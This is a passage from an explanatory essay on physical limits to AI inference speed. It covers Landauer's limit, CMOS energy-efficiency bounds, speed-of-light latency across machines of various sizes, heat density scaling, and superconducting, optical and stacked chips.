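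Nobody could build such a machine. Nearly all the energy in an ordinary computer is in the mass of its particles, and releasing it would turn the computer into a plasma at about 600 million degrees. Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. The machine would also have to remove its errors. Lloyd calculates that even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, removing the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun gives off.

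Small quantum computers reach the quantum speed limit, as both Lloyd and *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) point out, but only for the energy that drives their gates. They are slow because that energy is tiny.

Physicists also disagree about the exact bound. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* derives limits a thousand times tighter for parallel computing and a billion times tighter for serial computing. The 2017 review *Quantum speed limits* mentions an argument that energy alone does not determine how fast a computer can be. Even the tighter limits allow speeds far beyond anything a chip designer could use.

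### Switches made of ordinary matter

The same formula gives a more useful limit for a computer that has to stay solid. Chemical bonds have energies of a few electronvolts, and at one electronvolt (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules) the shortest possible transition takes about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds). Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, puts the limit for ordinary matter at about 10¹⁵ transitions per second. Beyond that, each transition would involve more energy than the bonds can withstand, and the material would start to break up. Lloyd applies this limit on single steps to a whole kilogram of ordinary matter, and finds that it could do about 10⁴⁰ operations per second if nearly every atom stored a bit.

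Sandberg estimates that current computers take about 100 picoseconds per switch, about five orders of magnitude slower than this limit. He notes that some semiconductor and optical devices switch in about a picosecond, only three orders of magnitude slower than the limit.

As with clock rates, neither gap measures how much faster an AI could run. Even the Groq rack takes nearly three million times as long to produce one token as a single 100-picosecond switching operation takes.

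### The energy of an erased bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information produces heat. The minimum for each bit is

k × T × ln 2 = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins, here about room temperature.

An AND gate can erase information. It outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. If the computer doesn't keep the inputs, the lost information ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. A NOT gate is reversible, because its input can be worked out from its output, so it erases nothing. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done in reversible steps, so in principle there is no minimum energy for computing. In practice, reversible circuits waste less energy the more slowly they switch, which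 makes them better suited to throughput than to serial speed.

Landauer's limit also caps how many operations per second ordinary circuits can perform on a given power supply. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes that an 8-bit operation erases about ten bits, which would allow 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Today's chips perform about 10¹³ per joule, so their efficiency could improve by about six and a half orders of magnitude. The number of erased bits is a rough guess, and *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) warns that bit operations and FLOP are not strictly comparable.

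Other estimates of the distance range from three orders of magnitude (a comment on *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress*) to ten (*Deterministic Retrieval at Scale*, 2026). Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what counts as one operation. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues, 2026) gives the energy of a single transistor. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) simulates a multiply-accumulate circuit and measures the power of an Nvidia B300 running Qwen3-1.7B.

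| Event | Energy | Multiple of Landauer's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at room temperature | 0.00287 attojoules | 1 |
| Switching reliably (100 kT) | 0.4 attojoules | 140 |
| Switching one of today's best transistors | 30–50 attojoules | 10,000–17,000 |
| One 8-bit multiply-accumulate, circuit only | 246 femtojoules | 86 million |
| The same, on a B300 writing for one user | 276 picojoules | 96 billion |

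An attojoule is 10⁻¹⁸ joules, a femtojoule is a thousand attojoules and a picojoule is a thousand femtojoules. The last row is the measured energy per token divided by the number of multiply-accumulates. The arithmetic uses less than 0.1% of that energy. Most of the rest goes into moving data and running the chip's general-purpose circuitry.

### How much better transistors can get

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated a nearer limit. CMOS is the standard way of building digital chips from silicon transistors. They add the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them:

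energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

where

- Q is the energy per transistor switch, 0.03 to 1 attojoule
- N is the number of switches, and of wires charged, per 4-bit operation, 30 to 3,000
- C is the capacitance of the wires, 20 to 200 picofarads per metre
- L is the average length of a wire, 12.5 to 190 nanometres
- V is the supply voltage, 0.1 to 0.6 volts

At the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, switching and charging each take about 0.05 femtojoules. Drawing values at random from the ranges many times gave a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, or about 0.2 femtojoules per operation. That is fewer operations per joule than the midpoints suggest, because in many draws one of the two energies is large and makes up most of the total.

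Converted to 16-bit numbers, the limit is about 207 times the H100's efficiency. In a summary of the paper, Ho and colleagues give the range as 50 to 1,000 times. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) puts progress at 40% a year. At that rate, starting from the H100's release in 2022, chips would reach the central estimate of 207 times around 2038, and the ends of the range around 2034 and 2043.

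Progress might slow before then. According to a National Academies publication, William Dally of Nvidia said that the large efficiency gains of the past decade came from shorter number formats, not from smaller transistors. Formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 4, and the limit assumes 4-bit numbers, so designers can gain little more this way.

Later work agrees with parts of the estimate. Mamaluy and colleagues put the practical minimum for reliable switching at 0.4 attojoules, within the range Ho and colleagues used for Q. If a multiply-accumulate takes 3,000 switches, it uses 1.2 femtojoules at that minimum, excluding wires. Scaling the 2023 estimate to 8 bits gives about 1.7 femtojoules for a multiplication and an addition.

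Today's circuits are far from this limit. The 246 femtojoules that Manohararajah and Thangarasa found are about 150 times higher, even though they exclude data movement. To approach the limit, chips would need better layouts and transistors that switch with far less energy. Mamaluy and colleagues doubt that a better digital switch would be enough, and favour analog circuits that replace thousands of switches with a few transfers of charge.

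*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the minimum energy for CMOS as about 100 femtojoules per operation, citing Ho and colleagues, whose own figure is hundreds of times lower. An H100 already uses about 350 femtojoules per operation at its peak 8-bit rate, so 100 femtojoules is closer to what good circuits use now than to a physical limit.

The lowest voltages in the 2023 estimate once looked unrealistic, because variations in manufacturing make many gates fail at around 0.1 volts. McCourt, Fiete and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable arithmetic circuits using less reliable (sub-digital) logic*, found in simulations that most of these failures do no harm. At such low voltages, a faulty gate only weakens its signal, and the next healthy gate restores it. The circuit gives a wrong answer only if a whole cluster of k gates fails:

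chance of circuit failure ≈ ½ × number of gates × (chance of gate failure)ᵏ

At 3.25 times the thermal voltage, or about 0.08 volts, k is about 8. With that k, if one gate in a hundred fails, a circuit of 10,000 gates has about a 5 × 10⁻¹³ chance of failing.

McCourt and colleagues think that chips designed this way could cut the energy needed to run AI models 10- to 100-fold. They have not built one, and leakage and random errors during operation remain unsolved. The design would mainly improve throughput, because transistors switch more slowly at such low voltages.

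When a chip serves a single user, moving less data can save far more energy than improving the transistors. Manohararajah and Thangarasa propose a chip that keeps a small model and its users' caches beside the arithmetic units. For twelve users, they calculate that it would use 690 times less energy per token than a B300 and produce a token every 50 microseconds for each user. They work for the company that designed the chip, which nobody has manufactured yet. They estimate that better software would roughly halve the B300's disadvantage.

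### The distance a signal can travel

No signal travels faster than light. Parts of a computer that have to exchange results within a time t can therefore be at most

distance = c × t

apart, where c is the speed of light. If one part has to send a request and wait for the reply, the maximum distance is half as large. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, and 16 centimetres in one cycle of an H100. Sandberg puts signals in optical fibre at about 70% of the speed of light and those in electric cables at 50–99%, so 2 × 10⁸ metres per second is a reasonable round figure.

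Suppose a machine is two metres across and runs a model with 100 layers, each of which needs one round trip across the machine. The round trips alone take

100 × 2 × 2 metres ÷ (2 × 10⁸ metres per second) = 2 microseconds

per token. Without drafting, one user can get at most 500,000 tokens per second, even if reading memory and doing arithmetic take no time.

| Size of the machine | One round trip | 100 round trips | Most passes per second |
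|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centimetres, a chip | 0.2 ns | 20 ns | 50 million |
| 20 centimetres, roughly a wafer | 2 ns | 200 ns | 5 million |
| 2 metres, a rack | 20 ns | 2 µs | 500,000 |
| 200 metres, a data centre | 2 µs | 200 µs | 5,000 |
| 2,000 kilometres, several cities | 20 ms | 2 s | 0.5 |

The figures in the first two rows are optimistic because the thin wires on a chip carry signals more slowly than a cable does. Erdil's 300 kHz limit for a kilometre-wide chip follows from the same reasoning, assuming a signal crosses the chip once per clock cycle.

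Sandberg concludes that communication has essentially reached its ultimate speed, while computation is still far from its own limit. That is true of signals in a cable, but sending data between AI chips takes much longer than the signal's travel time. A trip between two chips in the Groq rack takes 350 nanoseconds, while a signal travels two metres in ten. Most of the delay therefore comes from the electronics at either end, which engineers can improve.

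Changing the layout can also raise the limit. If 100 chips in a row each held one layer, exchanges within the chips would take 20 nanoseconds per token and the trip along the two-metre row would take another 10. The limit would rise from 500,000 passes per second to about 33 million. Like giving every weight its own circuit, this layout would leave most of the hardware idle when it serves a single user.

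The same delays affect a fast computer's communication with its surroundings. If a processor running at 1 GHz sends a command to a motor one metre away, it waits ten cycles for the signal's round trip, and far longer for the motor to move. Sandberg explains that fast sensors also have a problem with noise. A camera pixel that receives a million photons per second collects 10,000 in a hundredth of a second, but only one on average in a microsecond, so the picture becomes mostly noise. A fast mind therefore works best with small devices close by and with strong signals.

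### Smaller machines are harder to cool

A computer limited by signal speed can run faster only if it is smaller. In the extreme case Lloyd describes, the computer is a black hole, and a signal crosses it in about the time of one operation. Heat limits real computers long before they become that compact.

Suppose an engineer halves every dimension of a machine. Signals take half as long to cross it, so it can do twice as many steps per second. If each step uses the same energy as before, the machine produces twice as much heat, and it has only a quarter of the surface through which to lose it. Each square millimetre then has to shed eight times as much heat. In general, for a machine k times smaller and k times faster,

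heat per square millimetre ∝ k³ × energy per step

If the cooling per square millimetre stays the same, a computer's speed can rise only by the cube root of the improvement in its energy efficiency. The 207-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues estimate would allow a machine about six times smaller and faster. Forethought's figure of six and a half orders of magnitude would allow a speedup of about 150 times. Both speedups would be larger with better cooling, or if the machine started well below its heat limit.

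An example at the scale of atoms shows how severe the conflict between speed and heat becomes. A model with 70 billion one-byte parameters contains 5.6 × 10¹¹ bits. At one bit per atom and the density of diamond, it would fit into a sphere less than two micrometres across. If producing a token took a hundred signal round trips across the sphere, each token would take about 1.8 picoseconds, and the model could produce over 500 billion tokens per second. If each operation erased ten bits at Landauer's limit, the sphere would give off about 2,200 watts. Per square metre, that is about three million times the heat emitted by the surface of the Sun, so the sphere would vaporize at once.

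### Superconducting, optical and stacked chips

Superconducting circuits come closest to the limits on switching. Their switches are Josephson junctions, thin barriers between two superconductors, which can produce voltage pulses lasting a few picoseconds. A pulse between two clock ticks means 1, and no pulse means 0. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites two demonstrations. In 1999 a flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit, worked at up to 770 GHz, more than 100 times the clock rate of the fastest ordinary processors. In 2019 an 8-bit adder used only 24 kT of energy per junction.

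The adder's circuits work at about 4 kelvins, so 24 kT is about 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, half of Landauer's limit at room temperature. But removing a joule of heat at 4 kelvins takes at least 70 joules of work, and real refrigerators need several hundred. If a refrigerator needs 500 joules, each junction would use about 0.7 attojoules including cooling, still 40 to 70 times less than one of today's best transistors.

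Whole systems are far behind single circuits. An early prototype processor from IBM ran at 1 GHz, according to *Josephson junctions, superconducting circuits, and qubit for quantum technologies* (2024). *Learning dynamics on the picosecond timescale in a superconducting synapse structure* (2025) tested an artificial synapse and cites projections that a full network would be at least ten times as fast and as efficient as one made of semiconductors. *A System Level Performance Evaluation for Superconducting Digital Systems* (2024) models a machine for language models and acknowledges that promising devices do not show how a complete system would perform.

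Memory is a major obstacle, because superconducting memory stores much less data per unit of area than ordinary memory. Distance also becomes a bigger problem at very high clock speeds. At 770 GHz, a signal travels about a quarter of a millimetre per cycle, so it would need about 80 cycles to cross a two-centimetre chip.

Optical hardware can mean optical links or optical computing. Optical links can carry a lot of data over long distances with little energy, but signals in fibre travel no faster than those in a good cable. The links reduce delay only if they let engineers remove slower electronics or place more chips within reach of each other.

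Optical computing is harder, partly because beams of light barely affect each other, so a switch needs a special material or a conversion to electronics and back. The parts also have to be large, because the infrared light in common use has a wavelength of about 450 nanometres inside silicon, while transistors on an H100 are about 100 nanometres apart. In 2025 the company Lightmatter described an optical processor that ran several existing AI models. By the company's figures, it performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on about 80 watts. That is a fifteenth of the H100's peak rate, with fewer operations per joule.

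Stacking chips shortens the distances between them. Sixty-four chips the size of an H100 would form a flat square 23 centimetres wide, but a stack of them would be less than three centimetres wide and a few millimetres high. If each drew 700 watts and all the heat left through the top, the top would have to shed 64 times as much heat per square millimetre as a single H100. Channels for cooling liquid between the layers would help but would also push the layers apart.

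Memory is easier to stack than processors because it produces less heat. Since 2022, AMD has sold processors with an extra layer of SRAM on top. The first desktop version had a top clock rate of 4.5 GHz, while the similar chip without the extra layer reached 4.7 GHz. A commenter on *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* thinks designers could stack memory on whole wafers without raising the power density much. This is plausible, but DRAM loses its stored charge faster when it is hot, so heat from a busy processor underneath could still limit the stack. Stacked memory also mainly adds bandwidth, and in LIMINAL, more bandwidth brings diminishing gains unless the exchanges between chips get faster too.
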